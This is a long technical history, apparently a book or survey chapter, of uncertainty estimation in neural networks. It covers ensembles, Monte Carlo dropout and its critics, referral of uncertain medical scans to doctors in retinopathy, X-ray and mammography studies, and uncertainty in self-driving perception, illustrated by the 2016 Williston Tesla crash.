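In December 2016, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues at DeepMind proposed an alternative, also on safety grounds. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the point that overconfident errors "can be harmful or offensive", and wrote that in practice a system should "fail gracefully", the phrase OpenAI had used that summer. Their test assumed a system in which the model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold set by the user, and a person or a simpler model takes the remaining cases. If the confidence scores are reliable, accuracy on the answered cases should rise with the threshold. They tested a digit classifier on a mix of handwritten digits and letters, so that every answer it gave for a letter was wrong, and found that their method's confident answers were far more accurate than those of Monte Carlo dropout.

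The method is to train the same network several times, five by default, and average the predicted probabilities. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. An optional step adds adversarial images to the training data. On ImageNet, one network had an error of 22.2 percent and five had an error of 19.1 percent. Adding five more reduced it only to 18.7 percent.

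When the task is to predict a number, each network $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for the noise it expects. With $\mu_*$ for the average of the $M$ means, the ensemble's variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2.$$

If two networks predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 12 with a variance of 5, of which 1 comes from the expected noise and 4 from the disagreement between the networks.

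The method relies on training runs with different starting points ending at different solutions, but nothing in it forces the networks to disagree. Statisticians often add variety to an ensemble by training each member on its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this, but the networks did worse, perhaps because each resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples.

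### Osband's objection to dropout

Ian Osband, a reinforcement-learning researcher, made the sharpest criticism of Monte Carlo dropout at the 2016 workshop on Bayesian deep learning that Gal and Ghahramani had helped to organise. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but in a paper subtitled *Bayes, Bootstrap and the Dangers of Dropout*, he argued that the spread of dropout's predictions need not.

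Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended his calculation. They took a very simple network that adds up $K$ equal weights, each of which dropout removes with probability $d$, and trained it to predict numbers with an average of $\bar y$. Once training has finished, the variance between passes is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{K\,d\,(1-d)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-d)+d\big)^2}.$$

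This formula doesn't include the number of training examples or the noise in them. With 500 weights and an average of 10, the variance is 0.05 for a dropout probability of 0.2 and 0.20 for a probability of 0.5. Verdoja and Kyrki tested the 0.2 case on two sets of 3,200 numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and measured variances of 0.058 and 0.076. A textbook Bayesian calculation of how uncertain the average is would give variances of about 0.0003 and 0.03, a hundredfold difference.

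The spread also grows with the size of the number being predicted. If the numbers were temperatures averaging 10 degrees Celsius, recording them in kelvin would multiply the standard deviation between passes by 28. Verdoja and Kyrki saw similar effects in a network with several layers. They let its last layer add a constant to the output and trained the network on noisy data with a constant average. Training set the constant to that average and every weight to zero, so the spread disappeared however noisy the data were.

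Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stated the objection to dropout as a lemma that covers every network architecture. If the dropout rate is fixed, copying the whole training set any number of times leaves the spread of the network's predictions unchanged. One head and one tail are weak evidence that a coin is fair, and a thousand of each are strong evidence, but a dropout network would show the same spread in both cases. They admitted that the lemma was "somewhat contrived". They were concerned that agents that use uncertainty to decide what to explore could make arbitrarily poor decisions if they can't tell one observation from a thousand.

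The defenders' answer was to stop fixing the dropout rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agreed that the rate has to fall towards zero as data accumulate, and they showed that the Bayesian derivation already implies this. The quantity to minimise is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\omega) + \frac{1}{N}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}),$$

where $\omega$ is a random draw of the weights and KL measures how far $q$ is from the prior. The KL term pulls the dropout probability towards 0.5, but it is divided by the number of examples $N$, so the pull weakens as data accumulate. Developers could follow this by retraining with many different rates, which is very expensive for a large network and impractical for an agent that keeps collecting data. Gal and colleagues replaced dropout's on-off switches with values that vary smoothly between 0 and 1, so that training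 could adjust the probability together with the weights.

Gal and colleagues tested this on points scattered around a straight line. The learned dropout probabilities were near 0.5 with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. As the data increased, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimate of the noise approached its true value. Safety had by now become part of the argument for better calibration. They warned that a car's vision system with miscalibrated uncertainty might fail to "detect its own ignorance about the world" and that people could die as a result. Osband and colleagues replied that learning the dropout probability eventually improves the approximation, but that there is no guarantee of how quickly it does so or how close the result is to exact inference.

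Osband's objection only partly weakens the case for using the spread to decide which inputs to send to a person. Developers can choose the threshold by experiment, so they only need the spread to be larger for strange inputs than for familiar ones. The objection is more serious for the claim that the spread measures what the network has yet to learn, and that claim was the reason for preferring the method to any other score that rises on strange inputs.

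### Ensembles without a prior

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method "non-Bayesian", which left it open to the charge that it was unprincipled. They replied partly that dropout with an untuned rate is more plausibly an ensemble of overlapping networks than a Bayesian approximation, because any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the data. They also questioned the value of exact Bayesian averaging, which assumes that one of the candidate models is true and gradually converges on it. If none is true, a combination of several may do better, and even exact averaging is not necessarily robust when the data change.

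Osband favoured ensembles too. With two of the DeepMind authors, he had used one to guide exploration in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016). But by 2018 he and his co-authors thought ensembles lacked a prior, a source of uncertainty other than the data. If an agent has never received a reward, every network in its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited, so the predictions agree there without any evidence to support them.

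As a remedy, Osband and colleagues paired each network with a second one whose random weights stay fixed during training, and used the sum of the two outputs as the prediction. Suppose the correct output for a training example is 5, and the fixed networks in two such pairs output 3 and −2. The trainable networks learn to output 2 and 7, so both sums are 5. Far from the training data, the trainable networks have not learned to offset the fixed ones, so the sums are likely to differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues proved that this procedure, with suitable noise added to the data, gives exact Bayesian inference. For deep networks, they had experimental results but no such proof.

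### Doubts about the split

Writers still disagreed about dropout in 2025. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) defends it as an implicit form of resampling, in which removing weights stands in for removing training data, and says its estimates are often well calibrated. It concedes that weights depend on one another in ways that data points do not. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) presents the method but warns that it can fail far from the training data, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to flag unfamiliar inputs. The textbook attributes this to the random selections, which do not explore the possible weights well enough to represent the posterior.

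Some of the doubts came from papers that Gal co-wrote. Two are in *Bayesian Deep Learning*, the publication list of OATML, his research group at Oxford. In the abstract of a 2021 paper, he and his co-authors concede that existing methods "fall short of this promise" of reliability in safety-critical uses. In a 2024 paper, he and his co-authors identify a cause of bias in variational inference. Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's output unchanged, so the posterior has many equivalent peaks, but the usual approximations have only one.

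Comparing separately trained models has lasted better. In 2026, Gorbett and Jana applied the same idea to language models, but Zhang and colleagues found that year that models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them can still mislead.

Critics have also attacked the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) had used it to guide decisions, on the view that different kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. But the boundary between them was never sharp. Kendall and Gal noted on a 2017 poster that a more precise sensor can remove aleatoric uncertainty, and Gal avoided calling it "irreducible" in his thesis for the same reason. For example, blur in a photograph can count as noise or as missing knowledge, depending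 on whether the developers could get a better camera.

The entropy formula can also put uncertainty in the wrong category. If a poorly trained network gives (0.5, 0.5) on every pass, the formula counts all 0.69 nats as aleatoric, although more training data might remove the uncertainty. A hospital that sent doctors only the scans with high disagreement between passes would not send a scan with this output, even though the network can't tell the two classes apart. Selecting scans by total entropy would be safer in this case.

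In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), also on the Oxford list, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues argue that researchers use the two terms incoherently because they want to distinguish more quantities than two words can express. They propose starting from the decision that a prediction is meant to inform. They also show that popular entropy measures can be poor estimates of what people take them to measure. The measures can still be useful for choosing which data to collect, which is how Gal used them in 2017.

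## Medical imaging: sending uncertain scans to a doctor, 2016–2019

Gal's thesis argued that supervised models could endanger lives, and its first example was a system that looks for cancer in MRI scans. A physician choosing a treatment often relies on how confident the specialist who read the scan was. If the specialist uses a model and the scan shows something absent from its training data, the model may make an unreasonable suggestion that biases the specialist. Gal wanted the specialist to know when the model was guessing.

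Researchers who tested the idea on medical images mostly studied a different arrangement, in which the model alone reads the scans it is confident about and a doctor reads the rest. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, compared this to a junior doctor consulting a more experienced colleague about a difficult case. This arrangement saves doctors a great deal of work, but nobody would notice the model's confident mistakes, a problem *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned about.

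### The arithmetic of referral

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and misreads 100 of them. The hospital refers the 200 most uncertain scans to a doctor, and these include 60 of the errors. The other 800 scans contain the remaining 40 errors, so the error rate on the scans the model reads alone falls from 10 to 5 percent. In general, if the original error rate is $e$ and the hospital refers a share $r$ of the scans, which contain a share $c$ of the errors, the error rate on the rest is

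$$e' = e\,\frac{1-c}{1-r}.$$

Referring scans to a doctor lowers the error rate on the remaining scans only if the model makes errors more often on the referred scans than on the rest. If a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 scans, referring 200 at random would remove about 20 errors and leave the rate at about 10 percent. If the 200 most uncertain scans contained only 10 errors, referring them would raise the rate on the other 800 to 11.25 percent.

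The formula counts all errors equally, but some are much worse than others. Suppose that in 10 of the 100 errors, the model confidently classifies a patient close to losing their sight as healthy, and the other 90 are borderline cases. If all 60 errors in the referred scans are borderline, the error rate still halves, but none of the 10 patients in the greatest danger is referred to a doctor. Their cases now make up a quarter of the remaining errors, up from a tenth.

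Doctors also make mistakes, particularly on difficult scans. If they misread 15 percent of the 200 referred scans, that adds 30 errors to the model's 40. The hospital's error rate is then 7 percent across all scans, compared with 5 percent on the scans the model reads alone.

### Finding difficult scans of the retina

Leibig and colleagues studied diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It is a leading cause of blindness in people of working age, but early treatment can prevent the loss of sight. The team trained one network to detect mild or worse disease and another to detect moderate or worse disease, using 35,126 photographs of the retina from a public Kaggle competition. Clinicians had graded each photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). The team tested the networks on another 53,576 photographs from the same source and on 1,200 from a separate collection called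 Messidor.

They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predictions across Monte Carlo dropout passes. When they referred the most uncertain 20 percent of the Kaggle photographs, the mild-disease network's accuracy on the rest rose from about 87 percent to at least 90 percent. By the formula above, the referred photographs contained roughly 40 percent of the errors, twice the share that random referral would catch but less than in the example.

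They also compared the networks with clinical standards. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that a test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. For sight-threatening retinopathy, Britain's National Health Service (NHS) asks for at least 85 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. An older recommendation from the British Diabetic Association was 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. On Messidor, the networks met both standards without referring anyone. On the Kaggle photographs, they had to refer between 0 and 30 percent of cases to meet the standards, depending on the standard, the task and the network. A system that only just meets the NHS standard still misses 15 of every 100 patients with the disease, so it matters which cases it gets wrong with confidence.

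The ordinary softmax output was a poor guide to which photographs to refer to a doctor. For mild disease, choosing up to about 30 percent of the photographs this way was worse than choosing at random. Leibig and colleagues concluded that Bayesian methods were necessary for their results.

The dropout scores reflected some of the difficulties that doctors face. Some patients had one eye graded healthy and the other diseased, so their diagnosis was unclear. The network saw only one eye at a time, but at one uncertainty threshold, photographs from these patients still made up nearly 20 percent of those referred to a doctor and only about 8 percent of those retained.

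But the method did less well on unfamiliar images, which were the subject of Gal's argument. Leibig and colleagues showed their networks 49,101 ImageNet photographs, none of them of a retina. The networks were more uncertain about these, on average, than about retinal photographs, but they were also uncertain about many of the Kaggle retinal photographs, so the two groups overlapped. Leibig and colleagues also trained an anomaly detector to reconstruct the network's internal features, and it separated the two groups clearly. A hospital would therefore need one score for difficult scans and another for images that don't belong in the system.

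*Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2019) used Monte Carlo dropout in classifying skin lesions. Averaging each network's predictions over random passes improved the diagnostic performance of three standard networks by 1.4 to 2.2 percent. The best network improved most on basal cell carcinoma but showed no significant gain on melanoma, the more dangerous cancer.

### Predicting when doctors will disagree

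Referral assumes that a doctor can resolve the cases that are difficult for a model. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) presents evidence that this assumption is often optimistic. In one study it cites, radiologists diagnosing tuberculosis disagreed with their colleagues 25 percent of the time and with their own earlier readings 20 percent of the time. In the paper's own retinal data, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist for more than 20 percent of the images.

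They therefore trained a model to predict the disagreement itself, so that a hospital could get a second opinion where it was most useful. If a share $p_l$ of the doctors gives an image grade $l$, the chance that two grades drawn at random differ is

$$U = 1 - \sum_l p_l^2.$$

For an image that two doctors grade as mild and one as moderate, the disagreement $U$ is $1 - (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/9$. The usual approach would be to train a classifier to predict the shares $p_l$ and calculate $U$ from its output. Raghu and colleagues proved that this overestimates disagreement when doctors have information the model lacks, such as a patient's medical history.

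Suppose that half the patients with a certain retinal image have a medical history that leads every doctor to diagnose the disease, and the other half have one that leads every doctor to rule it out. The doctors never disagree about a patient. A classifier that sees only the image gives the disease a 50% probability, which implies that two doctors would disagree half the time. A model trained directly on disagreement would learn to predict no disagreement.

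In practice the advantage was small. The direct model ranked an image with high disagreement above one with low disagreement 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the best classifier. Raghu and colleagues then tested both models on a smaller set of images, most of them graded by more than ten doctors. For each image, three doctors had also discussed the case and agreed on a diagnosis. The models had to rank the images by how far individual doctors' grades differed from the agreed one. The direct model's ranking was about as good as one based on five doctors' grades, and the classifier's was about as good as one based on four.

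Predicting how much doctors will disagree about an image is useful for deciding which patients need a second opinion, but it does not measure the model's own uncertainty. The model learns which images in its training data doctors found hard to grade, so its estimate of disagreement could be wrong for an image unlike any in that data.

### Scans from another country

By 2019 Gal's group in Oxford had turned the referral experiment into a public benchmark. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) complained that researchers were comparing methods on tiny datasets with 4 to 16 input variables, and that the rankings did not carry over to medical images. They trained nine models for each method on the Kaggle photographs. All methods were about equally accurate before referral, so any differences after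 referral came from the quality of their uncertainty scores.

Referring half the photographs raised accuracy on the rest from 84.5 to 91.3 percent for Monte Carlo dropout, from 85.3 to 92.4 percent for an ensemble of dropout networks, and from 84.2 to only 86.1 percent for an ordinary network. These figures imply that the half with the highest uncertainty under dropout contained 72 percent of its errors. For the ordinary network the figure was 56 percent, not much better than the 50 percent expected from referring photographs at random.

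They also tested the models on photographs taken in India, with different equipment and a different population. Accuracy was lower, but referral still raised it, from 79.4 to 87.1 percent for the dropout ensemble.

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022), a larger follow-up, found a much less encouraging result. It tested more methods on the same two sources, using a network about ten times the size. The table gives its results for Monte Carlo dropout. AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well the network scores ill patients above healthy ones.

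| Photographs | Measure on the retained photographs | None referred | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Accuracy | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| United States | AUC | 91.4% | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| India | Accuracy | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| India | AUC | 94.0% | 87.4% | 65.3% |

On the American photographs, referring 70 percent removed about 94 percent of the errors. On the Indian ones it removed only about 73 percent, little better than the 70 percent expected from random referral. The fall in AUC was worse, because it means the model could barely distinguish the ill from the healthy in the photographs that remained after referral. Most of the other methods also failed. An exception was mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight its own independent distribution. It had one of the lowest AUCs on the American photographs, but on the Indian ones referral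 initially raised its AUC from 91.4 to 93.8 percent.

The standard check would not have revealed the problem, so a hospital that relied on it alone could have concluded that the system was safe to use. Before referral, the AUC was higher in India than in the United States, and almost every method met the NHS standard on the Indian data, while only the dropout methods met it on the American data.

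Filos and colleagues got a better result than the later test did from the same sources. For the dropout ensemble, the most uncertain half of the Indian photographs contained 69 percent of the errors in their test but only 52 percent in the later one. The reason is unclear. The teams used different networks and prepared the images differently, and either difference might explain the gap, so evidence about one network's uncertainty may not apply to the next version.

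Band and colleagues also studied a shift in severity, training models on photographs with at most moderate disease and testing them on severe cases. Referral worked here. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100 percent accuracy on the retained photographs after referring about half to a doctor, while the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. But three methods, including the ordinary network and mean-field variational inference, gave low uncertainty to many of their wrong answers. Some of these were severe cases confidently classified as healthy, which Band and colleagues called "particularly dangerous" because no expert would see them. The variational method had coped best with the change of country, so good performance on one kind of shift did not guarantee good performance on another.

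### X-rays from another hospital

Networks can also perform worse when moved between hospitals in the same country. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained and tested networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The networks performed significantly worse at an outside hospital in three of five comparisons. One network trained at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

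The network trained on both hospitals together had an AUC of 93.1 percent on new X-rays from the same two sources, but this overstated how well it could detect pneumonia. At the third system, in Indiana, its AUC was 81.5 percent. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2 percent of those from the NIH, so the hospital itself was a clue to the diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 86.1 percent on the combined data, and another network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9 percent of the time. When Zech and colleagues tested the jointly trained network on each hospital separately, which made this clue useless, its AUC was 80.5 percent at Mount Sinai and 73.3 percent at the NIH, both lower than in Indiana.

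They confirmed the explanation by training the network on sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With equal rates, the network performed consistently in Indiana. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the network did better on new data from those two hospitals but not on data from Indiana.

As in the tank parable, a network can learn an incidental clue, here the hospital a scan came from. If that clue is reliable in training, every network in an ensemble may learn to use it, and they could then agree confidently on a wrong answer elsewhere, which makes this a hard case for uncertainty scores. Zech and colleagues examined calibration, though they did not test ensembles. A well-calibrated model has a slope of 1 on a plot of actual against predicted frequency. Their slopes ranged from 0.047, for a network trained at Mount Sinai and used at the NIH,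 to 10.4, for one trained at the NIH and used at Mount Sinai. A fixed referral threshold would therefore have corresponded to very different rates of disease at each hospital.

Later models also performed worse on new data. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that one model's AUC fell from 76 to 67 percent on a newer and larger set of X-rays. In 2026, *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* still cited Zech and colleagues' warning that models that do well at the hospital where they were trained often do worse elsewhere.

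### CoDoC: learning whom to trust

Google researchers developed the referral idea further in a system called CoDoC. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and published it in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model that the hospital cannot alter. It uses only the model's ordinary score between 0 and 1 for how likely the disease is, so it needs no Bayesian method.

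To train it, developers collect past cases for which they have the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. CoDoC then estimates, for each score $z$, whether the model or the clinician did better. Let $a(z)$ be the change in sensitivity from giving the cases with that score to clinicians instead of the model, and $b(z)$ the change in specificity. With a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for how much sensitivity matters, the best rule is to defer when

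$$\lambda\,a(z) + (1-\lambda)\,b(z) > 0.$$

Suppose that sending cases with scores around 0.4 to clinicians would detect 3 more of every 1,000 cancers but cause false alarms for 1 more of every 1,000 healthy women. With equal weights, the sum is $0.5 \times 0.003 - 0.5 \times 0.001 = 0.001$, so CoDoC defers to clinicians. CoDoC keeps cases at scores where the model does better than clinicians, even if the model is often wrong there.

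Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in the United Kingdom, where two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Compared with that system, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25 percent while detecting as many cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66 percent. For tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, it improved on three of five commercial models. The other two were so much better than the radiologists that deferring to them barely helped, even when CoDoC trained on the test cases themselves.

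CoDoC also performed well on mammograms from an American population that the diagnostic model had not been trained on, after the researchers retrained the deferral rule on cases from that population with known diagnoses. Such retraining is a practical way to adapt a model to a new hospital, but the result doesn't show that the system would detect an unexpected shift in the data by itself, which was the ability Gal had wanted.

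All of these workflows were simulations. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) described CoDoC as helping AI systems to "know when they don't know", but also called the research "purely theoretical". It used historic data, and no clinician worked with the system. Doctors might read a case differently if they know that a machine has flagged it as difficult.

### The Swedish mammography trial

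A related workflow did reach a large randomised trial, MASAI, which compared AI-supported breast screening in Sweden with the usual reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial included 105,915 women, and the AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination. Every mammogram had a human reader, an important difference from the workflow that Leibig and colleagues had studied.

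On the trial's main question, screening with AI did not leave more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Earlier results had shown a 44 percent reduction in the radiologists' reading workload (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*). The radiologists also used the software to help detect suspicious findings, so the trial does not isolate the effect of choosing who gets a second reader.

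This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but it supports a risk score rather than an uncertainty score. The software, Transpara, searches each mammogram for suspicious regions. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, which used a later version, explains that the most suspicious region determines the examination's overall score, from 1 to 10. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* describes scores of 1 to 7 as low risk and 10 as elevated risk, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. The score is the software's estimate of how likely cancer is, with no separate estimate of how reliable that answer is.

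Suppose a network with Monte Carlo dropout examines two mammograms, ten times each. For the first, every pass gives a 2 percent chance of cancer. For the second, nine passes give 0 percent and one gives 20 percent. Both have the same average risk score, 2 percent, but the results vary only for the second. A third mammogram showing a textbook tumour might get 99 percent on every pass, a very high risk with almost no uncertainty. Risk-based triage would send the third scan to a second reader and treat the other two alike.

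Reserving a second radiologist for mammograms with high cancer scores is often a sensible use of radiologists' time in screening, since most women don't have cancer and a second reader is most valuable where cancer is likely. It offers less protection when a mammogram is unfamiliar to the software. If the software fails to recognise an unusual tumour as suspicious, it gives the examination a low score and only one radiologist reads it. That radiologist, who may be reassured by the low score, then has to catch a case that an uncertainty score was supposed to flag.

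In *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study, Transpara produced no score for 296 of 7,829 examinations for technical reasons. Five of the women without a score had breast cancer, including two whose cancers were found only between screenings.

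## Driving: passing uncertainty from perception to decision, 2016–2019

A hospital can set an uncertain scan aside until a doctor is free, but a car has to act within seconds. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was controlling the car's speed and steering. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph without braking, and the driver died.

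Kendall and Gal opened their 2017 computer vision paper with this crash, which they attributed to a perception system "confusing the white side of a trailer for bright sky". They argued that if the system had assigned high uncertainty to this mistake, it might have made a better decision and would probably have avoided disaster.

### What investigators found at Williston

Kendall and Gal cited the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, for this explanation, but its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), does not mention the sky. The explanation seems to have come from Tesla. In a blog post quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, the company wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer "against a brightly lit sky". DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reported this as the camera failing to distinguish the trailer from the sky.

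Nobody outside Tesla could confirm the company's account of the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, recovered images from the car, but none showed the collision. A witness who had been driving behind the truck thought sun glare was not a problem, according to the agency's report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

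NHTSA found no defect. Tesla had designed the automatic brakes to prevent rear-end collisions, and they engaged only if the camera and the radar both detected something to brake for. The camera's software recognised vehicles using a large collection of pictures of their rears, so the side of a trailer did not count as a target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers about their automatic brakes, and none had designed theirs for crossing traffic either.

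The NTSB concluded that the crash happened because the truck driver failed to give way and the car's driver was inattentive, having relied too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car's driver disengage from driving for long periods.

The crash supports the argument for uncertainty estimates only in part. A trailer seen from the side was unlike the rear views in the camera's data, so it may well have been an out-of-distribution input, which epistemic uncertainty is supposed to flag. There was also time to act, since NHTSA estimated that the truck was visible for at least seven seconds. A car travelling at 74 mph covers about 80 metres in 2.4 seconds, which is enough distance to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

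A high uncertainty score would not have stopped this car. To avoid unnecessary braking, the designers required the two sensors to agree before the car braked, so it drove on if the camera was in doubt. To prevent the crash, they would have had to change what the car did when it was uncertain and accept more unnecessary braking.

Another, simpler safeguard would have been to restrict automatic steering by road type, which requires no estimate of uncertainty. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the feature only on highways with entry and exit ramps, and this highway had ordinary intersections. The car could have identified the type of road from its GPS and map data. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers use such information to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for.

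### Probabilities instead of labels

In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017) used the same crash and the same bright-sky explanation to argue for changing the whole system. They divided a self-driving car's software into three stages. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction estimates where those things will move, and decision chooses how to drive. Usually each stage passes the next a single answer, such as "no car in the turning lane". If that answer is wrong, the later stages receive no indication that it was uncertain. McAllister and colleagues wanted every stage to accept probabilities as input and produce them as output.

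They illustrated this with a hypothetical intersection. An oncoming car is about to turn across the path of the self-driving car. Perception detects the car but misses the fact that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. They gave no figures, so suppose that perception puts the chance that the car is in the turning lane at 0.3. Cars in that lane turn 90 percent of the time, and other cars turn 2 percent of the time. The prediction stage then calculates

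$$P(\text{turn}) = 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.284.$$

Suppose also that a collision costs 100, that braking costs 5 and always prevents the collision, and that driving on leads to a collision if the other car turns. The decision stage compares the expected costs:

| What perception passes on | Chance of a turn | Expected cost of driving on | Cost of braking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
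| A 0.3 chance of being in the lane | 0.284 | 28.4 | 5 | Brake |
| "Not in the lane" | 0.02 | 2 | 5 | Drive on |
| A 0.03 chance of being in the lane | 0.046 | 4.6 | 5 | Drive on |

In the top two rows, perception made the same mistake of classifying the other car as probably not in the lane, but passing on the probability still prevented the crash. This protection can fail if the network is overconfident. In the bottom row, it reports 0.03 when it should report 0.3, so the self-driving car drives on as it would with a hard label.

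With these costs, the self-driving car brakes whenever the chance that the other car is in the turning lane exceeds about 3.4 percent. It will brake at nearly every intersection unless its perception system can often estimate that chance to be below the threshold. The scheme therefore needs accurate perception as well as probabilities that are well calibrated near zero, where developers need a great many examples to check calibration.

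McAllister and colleagues proposed using Bayesian deep learning for every component. They objected that the uncertainties from ensembles cannot necessarily be combined in a meaningful way. This objection seems weak in the intersection example, where the calculation needs only a probability for the turning lane, which an ensemble can supply. A stronger reason for a common framework was that developers could train all three stages together. Training a perception network alone might give as much weight to outlining clouds as to outlining the car ahead.

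### Problems they left open

Much of the pipeline did not exist yet. Researchers had built perception systems that output probabilities, but McAllister and colleagues knew of no work on prediction systems that took them as input. They suggested using a map that gives the chance that each patch of road will be occupied. Suppose the perception system assigns a 50 percent chance that a dim shape is a real object and, if it is real, an 80 percent chance that it is in the left lane and a 20 percent chance that it is in the right. The map would then show a 40 percent chance of an object in the left lane and a 10 percent chance of one in the right. Doing this for every object on a busy street, several times a second, was extremely difficult.

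It was also unclear what the perception system should pass on. It could send a set of samples, such as the outputs of many dropout passes, but this was too slow for many real-time systems. In slides for the same paper, McAllister and colleagues also noted that models tend to underestimate uncertainty. They worried that the errors from each approximation would add up along the pipeline, though they had no estimate of the total.

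Pedestrians and other drivers react to what the car does, but a pipeline that finishes predicting before it starts deciding treats their movements as unaffected by the car's choices. When it predicts three to ten seconds ahead, the places where other people might be can cover the entire road, so no path looks safe. McAllister and colleagues suggested predicting other people's movements together with the car's own choices. When two lanes merge, for example, the driver behind may slow down if the car starts to move over.

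They also wanted different measures of success. Vision researchers usually measured the share of pixels a network labelled correctly, but for a car it matters more whether the network misses an object or detects one that isn't there. When estimating distance, avoiding large errors matters more than millimetre precision. They proposed testing the system on scenes it had not seen in training and scoring its predictions by the probability it had given to what actually happened. They rejected the common practice of comparing a car's steering angle with a human driver's, since the car and the driver might be heading for different places.

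They proposed evaluating the whole vehicle by the probability of a collision or the expected number of people and vehicles hit, together with comfort and progress towards the destination. Collisions could not be the only measure, because a car that never moves would score best. They wanted developers to judge each component by its effect on these measures, so a better-calibrated perception network would count as an improvement only if the car drove better with it.

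### Which kind of uncertainty helps a vision system

Kendall and Gal's experiments tested the perception stage. Their network estimated aleatoric uncertainty in a single pass, by giving out a variance $\sigma^2$ along with each prediction $f(x)$, such as the distance to the object at one pixel. In its simplest form, the penalty during training was

$$\frac{\big(y - f(x)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 .$$

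If the estimated distance is wrong by 4 metres, the penalty is 8 when the network predicted a variance of 1, and about 1.9 when it predicted a variance of 16. The logarithm stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere, because doing so raises the penalty on accurate predictions. The network therefore learns which pixels are difficult without anyone labelling them.

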